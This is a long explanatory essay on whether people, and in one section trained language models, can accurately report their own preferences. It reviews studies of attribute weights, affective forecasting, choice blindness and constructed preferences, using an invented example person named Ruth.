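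People who used only one attribute had an easy task. Someone who chose every home by its size has one weight of 1 and eight weights of 0. If she names size she scores 1, and if she names anything else she scores about −0.13. Roughly half the people choosing homes used only one attribute, compared with 15 per cent of those choosing films, but the averages fell only slightly when the researchers left them out. The others could also report how much the attributes they used had mattered, not just which ones they had ignored. Across each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the average correlation was still 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, though only 0.42 for films. Real films with good plots may also tend to have good dialogue, which would make it harder for participants and researchers to tell which of the two had influenced a choice.

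Participants knew less about their methods than about their weights. More than half failed to name their method correctly, though guessing would have been right only about 17 per cent of the time. For example, a person might know that size and rent had both mattered to her but be wrong about whether she had considered how much bigger one home was or only that it was bigger.

People's accuracy also varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is noise, because a correlation calculated from only nine attributes is imprecise. The researchers measured reasoning ability, attention, experience of choosing homes or films, and how much insight people believed they had into themselves, but none of these reliably predicted accuracy. People who feel they understand their own choices may therefore be no better at describing them than people who don't.

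### What observers could work out

A person could describe her weights accurately just by remembering her choices and inferring the weights from them. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each observer all 100 choices that one earlier participant had made. The observer had to press the button for the option that person had picked, and at the end described that person's weights and method. The researchers paid observers extra for accurate answers, which they had not done for the original participants.

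The original participants still did better than the observers, with an average correlation 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. They were also somewhat more likely to name the right method. By Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, this counts as awareness. The test was also harder than Nisbett and Wilson's, because these observers had seen every choice, while Nisbett and Wilson's had read only a short description of the facts.

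The result suggests that the participants had peculiar access to their weights, but it doesn't show what that access consisted of. A participant may have remembered looking for a flat last year, or may already have believed that she hates small rooms. Morris and colleagues doubt that such memories and beliefs are the whole explanation, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their participant in age, race and the like did no better than other observers. They accept that these checks don't rule it out. What the access consisted of matters a great deal for a theory of introspection, but less for whether Ruth is right about her preferences, since she could be right because she remembers them.

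Decision scientists underestimated how well people know what matters to them in a choice. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 of these experts and asked them to predict the outcome. On average, the experts expected a correlation of 0.44 for weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. But the same experts predicted that 36 per cent of people would name their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

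However, the conditions made accuracy easier. People saw a table of nine attributes, which showed them what they might have been weighing, and they answered the questions straight after choosing. Someone who views a real flat may be put off by the smell of the stairs and never think to mention it. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that people would correctly describe influences that were conspicuous and plausible, such as the size of a home. The observers' results count against Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of such accuracy, but not against their warning about influences that nobody thinks of.

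The calculations also assumed that people kept the same weights throughout and that attributes didn't interact, as they would if someone cared about a garden only when the home was on the ground floor. Morris and colleagues argue that such errors add noise, so people were probably more accurate than the figures suggest. That seems right for these choices between tables, but it is no reason to expect the same accuracy when someone chooses a career or a spouse.

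### When the experimenter sets the preferences

In studies of people, researchers never see the true weights, only the ones that best fit people's choices. They can partly avoid this problem by training a preference into a language model, so that they know beforehand what a correct report would be.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models that OpenAI released in 2024. They invented preferences for a hundred characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor chose between refrigerators. The researchers randomly drew the weights each character gave to five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training material.

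When the trained models made new choices for the characters, the weights that best fitted those choices correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had set. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models to imagine being Macbeth and state how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The stated weights correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that fitted the models' choices. Common sense about condos can't explain this, because the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 for the same models without the training. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because the sessions contained no record of those choices.

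Plunkett and colleagues improved the reports by training the models on correct reports for half of the characters. When they tested the models on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The same kind of training also helped with a hundred new characters whose preferences nobody had set. In these cases, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, the models relied on their existing assumptions about the character. The correlations for the new characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

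All these preferences belonged to fictitious characters. A model that states how much Macbeth cares about ceilings is more like an actor who has absorbed a part than like Ruth describing what she values. The study does show that a system can acquire a preference purely from examples of choices and then describe it in numbers, but it doesn't show how. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training on the choices might have produced two separate tendencies, one to choose in a certain way and another to give a matching description.

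### Right for the wrong reason

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, try to tell these possibilities apart. They call a report faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if the process it describes causes the report. They count a report as introspection only if it is both.

A person's report can be faithful without being grounded. Suppose a magazine quiz tells Ruth that she is an introvert, and she has read that introverts like quiet. She tells people that she likes quiet, which happens to be true. But if she stopped liking quiet, she would still say so, because her statement comes from the quiz. The stockbroker who recites the weights from his training is in the same position, even if he follows them.

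Atkinson and colleagues repeated the earlier training on Qwen3, a family of openly available models of different sizes. Early in training, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes), chose well but described its preferences badly. The weights that fitted its choices correlated 0.82 with the weights the researchers had set, but its stated weights correlated only 0.25 with those that fitted its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report its preferences. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. The researchers offer only a tentative explanation for this.

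The 32-billion-parameter model shows that it is possible to act reliably on a preference without being able to say what it is. This result concerns one kind of machine and doesn't show how often people are in that position.

The delay may be specific to the set-up. When the researchers let the same model write out its reasoning before answering, the early slump in its reports largely disappeared, though they tried this on only one training run. They also repeated the training on two sizes of Gemma-4, a newer family. Across 15 training configurations, only the 31-billion-parameter version combined good choices with good reports. Its reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor. Other Gemma-4 runs produced good choices but bad reports, so the gap between choosing and reporting isn't confined to Qwen3.

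Atkinson and colleagues studied what changed inside the models when their reports became accurate. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. The researchers removed the effects of training from some layers and not others, and found that the accurate version of the Qwen3 model depended on preference information five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate version did. They suspect that a preference has to be stored early enough for later parts of the model to put it into words. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model gave poor reports when they trained all 40 of its layers, but much better ones when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

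They then devised a test of grounding that doesn't require understanding what a report means. They built 32 pairs of models and trained both models in each pair on the same new character. Both chose well, but only one gave accurate reports. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. If the same stored preference produces both the choices and the reports, the two patterns of contributions should be similar. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

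Similar patterns could still be a coincidence, so the researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the training's effect on the other task returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. We would expect this if the accurate models used many of the same components for choosing and for reporting.

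The evidence for grounding is only suggestive. The two groups' scores overlap, so the test can't show whether any particular model's report is grounded. The researchers also built all the accurate models on the late version of the 32-billion-parameter model and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so some other difference between the versions might explain part of the gap. They avoided this problem in a smaller analysis of a hundred characters, all built on the early version. There the similarity scores correlated only weakly with accuracy, at about 0.20, and the low end of the margin of error was close to zero.

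Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment using subtle visual cues, which can change how much weight people give an attribute in ways they would find hard to predict. If people's reports changed to match, that would be good evidence that the weights themselves were influencing the reports. If Ruth had taken her answer about quiet from a quiz, she would give the same answer as before.

### What a match with choices cannot show

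Suppose Ruth makes a hundred choices between cabins and then says she cared only about how isolated they were. Her choices fit this perfectly, and the researchers are satisfied that her report is also grounded. She is right about how she chooses cabins, but she may still be wrong that she values solitude. Her choices and her report both come from her belief that she loves being alone, so they would agree even if that belief were false. Her trips to the bakery queue are better evidence, because by then she was reacting to solitude rather than choosing it based on what she expected.

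The same applies to the people who chose homes, since none of them lived in the homes they chose. Their reports matched what had guided their choices, but the study didn't measure whether they would have been happy living there.

A weight of zero is just as easy to misread. Someone might choose every home by size to get through a hundred choices without too much effort. Her weight for traffic would be zero, but after five years beside a motorway she might discover that she cared about traffic a great deal. Morris and colleagues warn that the weights people use when choosing from tables of attributes may differ from those they use in real life.

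More time and better experiments could overcome some of these difficulties. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a limit that would remain even if we knew what a person would do in every possible situation. Her behaviour depends both on what she wants and on how she turns her wants into choices. An observer sees only the combined result, and can always make up for a different guess about one by changing the guess about the other. Suppose Ruth always books the cabin when she could have had the coach tour:

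- She prefers the cabin, and she always picks what she prefers.
- She prefers the coach tour, and she always picks what she doesn't prefer.

Both explanations fit every booking she has made and predict the same future bookings, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. The second sounds absurd, but Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, gives little reason to reject it. "Always picks the worse option" is hardly more complicated than "always picks the better one".

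For real people, Occam's razor may even favour the wrong explanation. Ruth sometimes books the wrong dates, gives in to a persuasive advertisement or chooses badly because she is tired. A sensible account of her has to separate what she wants from these lapses, which makes it long. It is simpler to suppose that she wants everything she chooses, including the wrong dates, and never makes a mistake, or that she wants nothing and merely behaves in a certain way. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs further assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and cannot get them from her behaviour or from a preference for simplicity.

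The shoppers' choices in the stocking study fit two explanations equally well. Either the shoppers had no real preference among the identical pairs and were biased towards the last one they looked at, or they like stockings better when they are on the right. We reject the second explanation because of what we already believe about people and stockings. *Using lying to detect human values*, a short post that builds on the same result, makes a similar point about anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's later estimates towards it. Almost everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias, but the post holds that there is no principled way to deduce this from behaviour alone.

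The post suggests that people agree because each uses a model of their own values to interpret others, who are built in much the same way. This plausibly explains why observers so rarely take the absurd explanation seriously. But the post also claims that we use these models to define what our values are. If so, Ruth's model could hardly be wrong about what she values, and her surprise in the silent cabin would be hard to explain.

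Statistical studies of choice build in an assumption of the same kind. Morris and colleagues used a standard formula for the probability that a person picks option A over option B:

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

Here V(A) and V(B) are the total values of the two options, calculated from the person's weights, e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and β measures how consistently she picks the option with the higher value. If A is worth 0.5 more than B and β is 4, she picks A about 88 per cent of the time. If all her weights are reversed, so that A is worth 0.5 less than B, and β is −4, the two minus signs cancel and she still picks A about 88 per cent of the time. No one can tell from her choices alone whether she tends to pick what she values more, or has the opposite values and tends to pick what she values less. The researchers allowed only positive β, so they assumed from the start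 that people tend to choose what they value more.

This assumption is reasonable, and without something like it nobody could learn anything about people's preferences by watching them. But it limits what agreement between reports and choices can show. If we ask Ruth whether she prefers the cabin or the coach tour, and use her answer to decide between the two explanations of her bookings, we can't then count the same bookings as independent evidence that her answer was true. Other evidence can help, such as her relief when she arrives or how early she packs to leave, although reading relief in her face also requires assumptions about how people show what they feel.

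If a reasonably competent chooser says that traffic mattered most to her but repeatedly picked homes on busy roads when quieter ones were available, she has probably misdescribed her weights. She needn't have been lying. A commenter on *Using lying to detect human values* makes this point, having mostly seen people who sincerely believed that they were kind or loved animals but failed to notice their own behaviour. Whether an observer should trust her choices over her word is a separate question.

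Some statements are also too vague for choices to contradict. Another commenter remarked that we learn almost nothing from "I value animals" but would learn more from "I value animals more than economic growth". Ruth's choices can't contradict her claim that she values solitude either, because it fits both a life with two weeks alone every year and a life with none. If she said she would rather spend her savings on a month alone than on a family holiday, her next booking could show she was wrong.

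## Mistaken forecasts and invented reasons

Suppose Ruth spends her savings on a month alone in a cabin, comes home disappointed, and tells her sister that she chose the cabin for its silence. She may have been wrong about what the cabin was like, how she would feel there, or why she picked it, and she may misremember what she hoped for. Some of these mistakes would not show that she was wrong to believe she values solitude. Psychologists have produced all of these kinds of mistakes in experiments, but the results are often weaker evidence about people's values than they first seem.

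### Wanting as a prediction

In *Miswanting*, Gilbert and Wilson (2006) define wanting as a prediction of liking. On their account, someone who says "I want a doughnut" means roughly that she doesn't feel as good as she might and thinks eating a doughnut will fix this. Miswanting occurs when the prediction is wrong. In one of their examples, you order a cheeseburger and find that you have no interest in eating it, even though it looks and smells as cheeseburgers always do.

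The diner knew what the burger was like but mispredicted his own reaction to it, as Ruth did with the silent cabin. But the definition doesn't fit every want, since a parent who gets up for a sick child doesn't expect to enjoy it. We also can't infer much from one uneaten burger about whether the diner generally likes burgers.

Psychologists call predictions of one's own feelings affective forecasts. Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* (2003) divides them into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People are usually right about whether it will be good or bad. In one study, college students competed for a hypothetical date. Some predicted how they would feel if they won or lost, while others won or lost at random and then rated their mood. Every forecaster expected to feel better after winning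 than after losing, and the winners did feel better on average than the losers. But the forecasters overestimated how good or bad they would feel.

This exaggeration also affected people's choices. In another version of the game, the researchers offered students a herbal drug that supposedly improved mood. Students who imagined losing asked for a larger dose than those who had just lost.

People can also predict the wrong emotion. Wilson and Gilbert describe a study by Woodzicka and LaFrance in which women expected to feel mainly anger if a job interviewer asked them sexually harassing questions. Women who faced those questions in an actual interview mostly felt fear. They had misjudged their reaction, but their fear is not evidence that they minded harassment less than they had thought.

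Wilson and Gilbert use the term impact bias for the tendency to overestimate an event's lasting effect on one's feelings. Researchers have found it in many groups, including voters, dieters, professors and people with a phobia of snakes. College football fans, for example, overestimated how happy they would be the day after their team won. A single measurement the next day can't show whether the fans overestimated their initial joy or underestimated how quickly it would fade.

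Psychologists have two main explanations for the bias. One is focalism, concentrating on the event and forgetting everything else that will affect one's feelings. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* gives the example of people who imagine the freedom of a lottery win but forget the tax problems and the relatives asking for money. The other is immune neglect, underestimating one's ability to adapt. The football fans provide good evidence for focalism, because they expected to think about the game more than they did. When researchers had fans write out how they would spend the following days, the fans' forecasts became less extreme, though still too extreme.

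### What people think the question means

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that part of the impact bias comes from how people interpret the question. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some days later. After the event, they ask how happy people feel in general, without mentioning the event. Someone who has just pictured her candidate winning may think the first question is about the victory. She would then predict how she will feel about the victory, but later report how happy she is overall.

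Levine and colleagues tested this with the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, 394 students who preferred Barack Obama or John McCain predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be if Obama won. The researchers asked half about their happiness in general and half about their happiness with the result. The wording made almost no difference to the average predictions, which were 7.4 and 7.5 among Obama's supporters and 3.0 and 3.1 among McCain's.

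In the three days after the election, the researchers again asked some students about their general happiness and others about their happiness with the result. The first group had overestimated the effect of Obama's victory, his supporters by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) and McCain's by nearly one and a half. The second group had predicted much more accurately. McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 when the later question named the election and 0.30 when it didn't.

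The correlation of 0.89 may make the forecasts look more precise than they were. It combines two groups with very different ratings, so much of it could reflect students simply knowing which candidate they wanted to win. The group averages are better evidence that people didn't exaggerate.

The researchers then asked 200 other students how they had understood the question. Of those who had predicted their general happiness after their candidate won, 75 per cent thought the question was about how they would feel when the result came to mind. They predicted more happiness (7.7) than students who thought it was about how they would feel for most of the day (7.0).

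Clearer questions reduced the exaggeration. Before an exam, some students predicted how they would feel about their grade and said whether it would affect their overall mood before forecasting their general happiness. Their forecasts were more moderate than those of students who answered only the usual question. They predicted a happiness of 7.4 if their grade was better than expected and 5.1 if it was worse, compared with 8.4 and 4.3 in the other group.

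The same students also overestimated their grades. Sixty per cent expected a grade in the A range, but only 18 per cent got one. A student could predict exactly how a C would make her feel and still be disappointed because she had expected an A.

### The dispute over the impact bias

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They objected mainly to Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies. In their view, it omitted many studies that contradicted its claim, classified others badly, combined conditions designed to have opposite effects, and recorded some results wrongly. They also suggested that focalism could explain why people misread the question, because someone who expects an event to affect her strongly will naturally think the question is about that event.

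Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied with new analyses in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. Students who thought the election more important were not reliably more likely to misread the question. The extra questions about the exam had not led students to expect to think less about their grade, so reduced focalism probably didn't explain their more moderate forecasts.

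The two sides still disagree about how accurately people predict the feelings about an event that they report immediately afterwards. From the meta-analysis's seven studies of this kind, Levine and colleagues calculated an average exaggeration of about zero, while Wilson and Gilbert's corrections raised it to half a standard deviation. Neither figure is secure with so few studies. Even with these corrections, people's predictions were more exaggerated when researchers waited and then asked about their feelings in general.

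Levine and colleagues also showed how quickly a feeling can fade once people's attention moves elsewhere. Ninety-four people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Their predictions averaged 4.9 out of 9. Others read the whole article. Those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.3, those who first answered a few questions, such as how well written the article was, averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9. The difference between 4.9 and 4.3 was too small to rule out chance, but it suggests some exaggeration, so the experiment doesn't show that people predicted even their immediate feelings exactly.

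Levine and colleagues conclude that the impact bias is both dead and alive, which seems fair. People overestimate how much an event will affect their mood in the following days, but it is less clear that they overestimate how strongly they will feel when they think about the event. More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* used virtual reality and again found that people predicted stronger emotions than they felt. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls the findings inconsistent, because studies have reported overestimation, underestimation and accuracy. It also notes that two-thirds of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words like "error", "bias" and "failure" in their titles.

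### What a bad forecast says about values

Most of these studies show errors in predicting future mood, which is a poor measure of what people value. Levine and colleagues point out that, years after a child's death, parents may feel extreme distress only on the infrequent occasions when they think about it, and may otherwise feel much as they did before. Nobody would conclude that they no longer cared, or that they needn't keep their other children safe. Similarly, a McCain supporter who felt cheerful by the weekend could still have cared a great deal about the result.

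An exaggerated forecast can lead to a bad choice if it also ranks the options wrongly. In an invented example, Ruth expects to enjoy a cabin holiday 9 out of 10 and a coach tour 6. If she would in fact enjoy them 7 and 5, she has exaggerated both but ranked them correctly, so she may pay too much for the cabin but will still choose the holiday she would enjoy more. If she would in fact enjoy them 5 and 6, her forecast leads her to the wrong holiday. A study that compares the forecast and the experience of a single event can't show how often people rank their options wrongly. Forecasters in the dating game considered both winning and losing, and they ranked the two correctly.

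Even a wrong ranking would show only that Ruth had misjudged her enjoyment. To conclude that she had misjudged her values, we would also have to know that she wanted the holiday for enjoyment and that her reaction was typical of her. If she went to the cabin to finish a book and did, she may have got what she valued even though the month was miserable.

### Asking someone who has been there

Ruth might predict her month better by asking how much a previous guest enjoyed the cabin. Gilbert and three colleagues tested this kind of advice in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (*Science*, 2009). In one experiment, women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. They were more accurate when they knew how much another woman from their social circle had enjoyed her speed date with him than when they had seen his profile and photograph.

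This result doesn't show that the other woman knew more about their values. She had met the man, so her rating contained information about the outcome that his profile lacked. A previous guest could warn Ruth about the sawmill in the same way.

The second experiment is better evidence that people misjudge their own reactions. People predicted how they would feel after a peer evaluated them. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew how someone else had felt about that peer's evaluation than when they had previewed their own. Those who had seen the evaluation already knew the outcome, so their remaining error was about how it would affect them. Most people nevertheless expected the profile or the preview to be more useful than another person's report.

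In a 2015 paper, Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues concluded that asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend. But asking others works only if people react in similar ways. If Ruth asked a friend who had been happy in the cabin for a whole fortnight, she would learn that it was comfortable and quiet, but the friend's answer would mislead her about how she would feel on her third evening.

### The swapped photograph

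Researchers who study choice blindness ask people to explain a choice they have just made, rather than to predict how they will feel. Before asking, the researchers secretly replace the chosen option with the rejected one. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes the original study, in which people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. Three times, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants pointed out only 13 per cent of the swaps. After the rest, they seemed to accept the photograph and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

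Researchers have reported similar results with tastes, smells, sounds, textures, and moral and political opinions. The proportion of swaps that people notice varies widely. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the face study on a computer in Singapore. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* studied people who had to identify someone they had seen, and found that warnings led them to notice swaps sooner but not more often. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* compared sad faces with neutral ones. The table compares their results with those of Grassi and colleagues' own experiments.

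| Task | People | Swaps | Reported at once | Reported at once or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces on a computer, Singapore | 32 | 160 | 17% | 75% of people reported some problem |
| Identifying a person | 119 | 238 | 19% | 61% |
| Neutral faces | 60 | 180 | not separated | 34% |
| Sad faces | 60 | 180 | not separated | 18% |
| Colour photographs (Grassi and colleagues) | 41 | 328 | 56% | 92% |
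| Faces (Grassi and colleagues) | 23 | 184 | 60% | 72% |

The low rate of immediate reports has been replicated, but the rate isn't fixed. An average of these figures would mean little, because the tasks differ and the researchers counted later reports differently. For example, asking people whether anything seemed odd is a weaker test than asking them to pick out the swapped pairs.

The evidence is mixed on whether people notice more swaps when the choice matters to them. Grassi and colleagues cite one study in which children detected about 85 per cent of swaps between familiar chocolate brands, and another in which people noticed nearly all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. But when Grassi and colleagues offered some of their own participants a chance to win money, it made no clear difference. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness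 in Adolescents and Children* also found no general effect of personal relevance. Adolescents immediately reported about 11 per cent of swaps on subjects that were highly relevant to them and about 10 per cent on other subjects. Familiarity may better explain the chocolate result, because children who know the brands well can easily tell them apart.

### Noticing a swap and keeping quiet

Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people noticed the swaps but didn't mention them. In their first experiment, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and picked the one in each pair that they thought had received the higher rating in a photography contest. For eight pairs, the computer then showed them the other photograph for five seconds, and they had to explain their choice. At the end, the researchers told them about the swaps, gave them a sheet with all 30 pairs and asked which ones had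 been swapped.

People immediately reported 185 of the 328 swaps. Later they identified 115 of the 138 they had let pass, and on average each person wrongly picked fewer than one pair. Ten people said nothing about any swap during the experiment, and nine of them explained that they had thought the swaps were part of it. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key. Eight of the ten who said nothing reported that they had made up reasons for the photograph on the screen.

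The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen when someone is surprised. Pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when people didn't report the swap at the time. Pupil size predicted fairly well whether a trial contained a swap, but not whether the person would report it.

This is strong evidence against assuming that people who say nothing about a swap failed to notice it, at least with colour photographs. The evidence about faces is weaker. In the second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white portraits of women, as in many earlier studies. Afterwards they identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time, and they wrongly picked about two other pairs each. Their pupils widened even after swaps they never identified. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten which faces were involved, since unfamiliar faces are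 hard to remember, or their brains may have registered a mismatch without their realising it. Grassi and colleagues favour the view that people were generally aware of the swaps, but wider pupils alone can't prove that.

Their method also has limits. People took the memory test after learning about the swaps, so some may have worked out which pairs were involved. Someone who sees the wrong picture on a computer can also suspect a faulty program, whereas someone handed a photograph by an experimenter has no such explanation. She may trust the photograph over her memory, or find it awkward to accuse him of cheating. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people in these two experiments noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they didn't point out, but we can't assume the same proportion holds for the original study.

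### What the invented reasons show

When someone fails to notice a swap, the most direct conclusion is that she has lost track of which option she picked. She may have forgotten, or never looked carefully enough to remember. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* concludes that poor memory alone doesn't produce the effect. Researchers altered three answers from each of 88 people, for example by changing a rating from "sympathetic" to "less sympathetic", and people detected 41 per cent of the changes.

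If she then explains why she chose the photograph in her hand, she gives a false account of her choice. This error about her reasons supports Nisbett and Wilson's view that people can give a plausible explanation without knowing the real cause. But the experiment doesn't show that people invent reasons when nobody has tricked them. And if she noticed the swap and made up a reason to be polite, she hasn't made an error about herself.

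Her explanation may also correctly describe something she likes. Suppose she says she chose a woman for her smile. She didn't choose that woman, but she may well like the smile, and perhaps smiles in general. Her mistake about one photograph would not make her wrong about her taste.

Accepting the swap also doesn't prove that she had no preference, because someone who slightly prefers one face loses very little by accepting the other. In Grassi and colleagues' second experiment, people reported swaps less often when the two faces had similar attractiveness ratings, and more often when they were confident in their choice. Some participants said they had found it hard to choose between two pictures, or had changed their minds when they saw the other one.

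In the first experiment, the researchers asked people which photograph had done better in a contest, not which one they preferred. The experiment tested whether people noticed that the computer showed the wrong answer, so its results aren't evidence about their own taste in photographs.

A commenter on *Why Do I Think I Have Values?*, an essay about how people picture themselves, says choice blindness shows that people only think they value certain things in a partner or in politics, because they see themselves as more purposeful than they are. However, a person can lose track of which stranger's photograph she picked and still know that she wants a kind husband. To test this claim, researchers would need to swap things that people had cared about for years and see whether they noticed. The evidence that Grassi and colleagues review suggests that people detect more of the changes when their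 attitudes are strong.

### Listing reasons for liking a poster

Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that looking for reasons can change what people choose. In a 1993 study, *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, people evaluated two types of poster, art prints and humorous pictures, and chose one poster to take home. Those who first thought about why they liked or disliked the posters tended to choose a different type from those who didn't. Three weeks later, they were also less satisfied with their choice than the other group.

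The researchers suggest that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to describe. Someone can easily say why a picture of a cat is funny but may be unable to say what pleases her in a painting of water lilies. When the reasons she can state favour the cat, she concludes that she prefers it and takes it home. Her original reaction later returns, and she regrets the choice.

If this explanation is right, people in the study were wrong about their preferences as well as their reasons. A person misjudged which poster she liked better because she had misidentified what she liked about them. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that someone can talk herself into a false belief about what she values, though a taste in posters is minor compared with a love of solitude.

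Her regret could have other explanations. A joke may wear thin sooner than a painting, so people who chose the humorous posters might have become less satisfied whether or not they had listed reasons. Thinking about reasons might also have made people more critical of whatever they took home. Or it may have given them a real but short-lived preference for the cat. In that case, they correctly reported what they preferred that day and misjudged only how long the preference would last. The result is a reason to be careful with lists of reasons, but not to stop making them. Writing down why she liked a cabin might help Ruth notice that it had no heating before she spent a month there.

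### Why other reports can still be accurate

Morris and colleagues found that people could describe fairly accurately how much each attribute had influenced their choices between homes. This doesn't conflict with the failures described above, because the tasks require people to know different things.

| Task | What the person has to know | What she has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Describing her choices between homes | How much each listed attribute mattered | Nine named attributes and a hundred choices she has just made |
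| Predicting her mood after an election | How often she will think about the result, and what else will happen that week | Her imagination and memories of earlier elections |
| Explaining a swapped photograph | Which face she picked, and that someone has replaced it | One brief look at two strangers |
| Explaining why she likes a poster | What in the picture causes her reaction | A reaction that she may have no words for |

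The list of attributes made the question about homes easier. Poster choosers had to find the relevant features for themselves.

Repetition also makes the task easier. Someone who has picked the larger home a hundred times has had many chances to notice that she cares about size. If an experimenter claimed that she had picked the smaller one, she could check the claim against her usual rule, even if she had forgotten that pair. A person who slightly preferred one unfamiliar face has no such rule and must rely on her memory of a single look.

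People describing their choices between homes also didn't have to predict anything. By contrast, the accuracy of a forecast about one's feelings after an election depends partly on what else happens that week, such as an exam, a party or a cold. A person can know exactly how much she cares about the result and still mispredict how she will feel.

Ruth's answers about her cabins might therefore vary in accuracy. If she compared forty listings last night and says she mostly went by distance from the road, she is probably right. If she says she preferred one of two similar cabins because of its blue door, she may be guessing. If she says she will be happy there for a month, she would do well to ask a few people who have tried it, preferably people who, like her, get lonely by the third evening.

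## When forming or stating a belief changes the preference

If Ruth believes that she loves solitude, she may book more time alone, defend the habit to her friends and grow used to quiet evenings. After a year, she may love solitude more than she did at the start, whereas believing that it will rain at the cabin has no effect on the rain. Even a researcher's question could change her preference, because she may have to decide what she wants in order to answer it.

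### Three models

The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He thought that people already have preferences but make mistakes at first when a choice is unfamiliar, and that they discover what they want through practice and reflection. Inconsistent choices should therefore become rarer with experience.

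Other researchers think people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than report one they already had. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, repeats a story about three baseball umpires. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence on preferences fits the third umpire best.

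A preference might also come to match the person's own description of it. On this model, the preference may or may not have existed before she described it, but it moves towards whatever she says it is, or thinks she has said it is.

A hypothetical experiment shows how the models differ. Researchers randomly split two hundred people into two equal groups. They ask one group whether a night in the cabin is worth £20 and the other whether it is worth £80, then ask everyone for the most they would pay. The average answer is £35 in the £20 group and £65 in the £80 group.

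| Model | The two averages after many nights in the cabin | A different kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | They converge | Shows no lasting difference between the groups |
| Construction | They may stay apart while researchers keep asking for a price | Gets new answers, shaped by the new question |
| Self-fulfilment | They stay apart | Shows that people who offered more now also like the cabin more |

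### Prices from a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, ran experiments much like this one. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a dollar price, said whether she would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most she would pay. A random device determined which answer counted towards a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

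Students with the highest fifth of numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest fifth offered $16. Each average comes from only about eleven students, but the numbers influenced offers for all six products. The students had little idea how much a product was worth to them, yet more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

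The students may not have known what keyboards cost, so the researchers switched to an unpleasant noise, which has no shop price and which people could hear before pricing it. They asked some of the 132 participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated, nine times, the least they would accept for hearing the noise. On average, people wanted 40 cents after the 10-cent question, 60 cents after the 50-cent question and 44 cents if they had been asked neither. Both the 10-cent and 50-cent groups wanted more money for longer noises, as you would expect of people with real preferences, but the gap between them showed no sign of narrowing over the nine trials.

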